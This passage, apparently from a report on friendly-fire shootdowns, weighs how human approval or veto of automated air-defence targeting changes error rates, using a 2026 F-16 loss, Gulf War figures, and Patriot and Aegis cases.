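The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that US Central Command has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, and that a full investigation is under way. The Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), so searches for later cases will need both terms.

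### When people add errors of their own

Friendly fire was common long before software chose targets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress, attributes 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to it. In the few earlier cases with good data, friendly fire caused at least 10 percent of losses. Giving people more control over a weapon can therefore replace software errors with human ones.

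Whether human control reduces friendly shootdowns depends on what the people are allowed to do. In approval mode, a person can block a launch the software proposes but cannot start one it has not proposed. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a ship whose software wrongly proposes to fire at 10 of them. If the crew refuses 8 of those proposals, 2 aircraft are shot down. If the crew can also fire on its own judgement, and mistakenly shoots down 3 of the other 990 aircraft, the total rises to 5, which is still fewer than the 10 the software would have shot down alone. But if improved software made only one wrong proposal, it would shoot down 1 aircraft alone, while the same crew would shoot down about 3, nearly all through its own mistakes.

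A ship could require the software and the crew to agree before any launch. That rule might have saved the airliner in 1988, if Aegis really had labelled it civilian. It would have protected the Super Hornets less, because faulty equipment had left them labelled "unknown", and a ship that never fired at unknown tracks would be an easy target for missiles. The rule would also stop a crew from firing at a real missile that the software had labelled friendly.

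Human checks can still prevent mistaken launches, but inquiries miss most of these cases because they begin with a shootdown. The 2003 count of Patriot engagements also leaves most of them out. The best example covered here is from 2003, when a Patriot battery's officers examined a supposed missile's flight data and held fire, probably saving an American jet, though the story rests on unnamed soldiers.

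*Gettysburg*'s third Super Hornet may be another. The ship targeted it but did not shoot, and the published accounts do not explain why. A sailor may have recognised the jet, the cease-fire order may have arrived in time, or the jet may have landed first. The Navy could help other crews by publishing the reason. If somebody did speak up, what they noticed and how they got others to listen would be useful in training.
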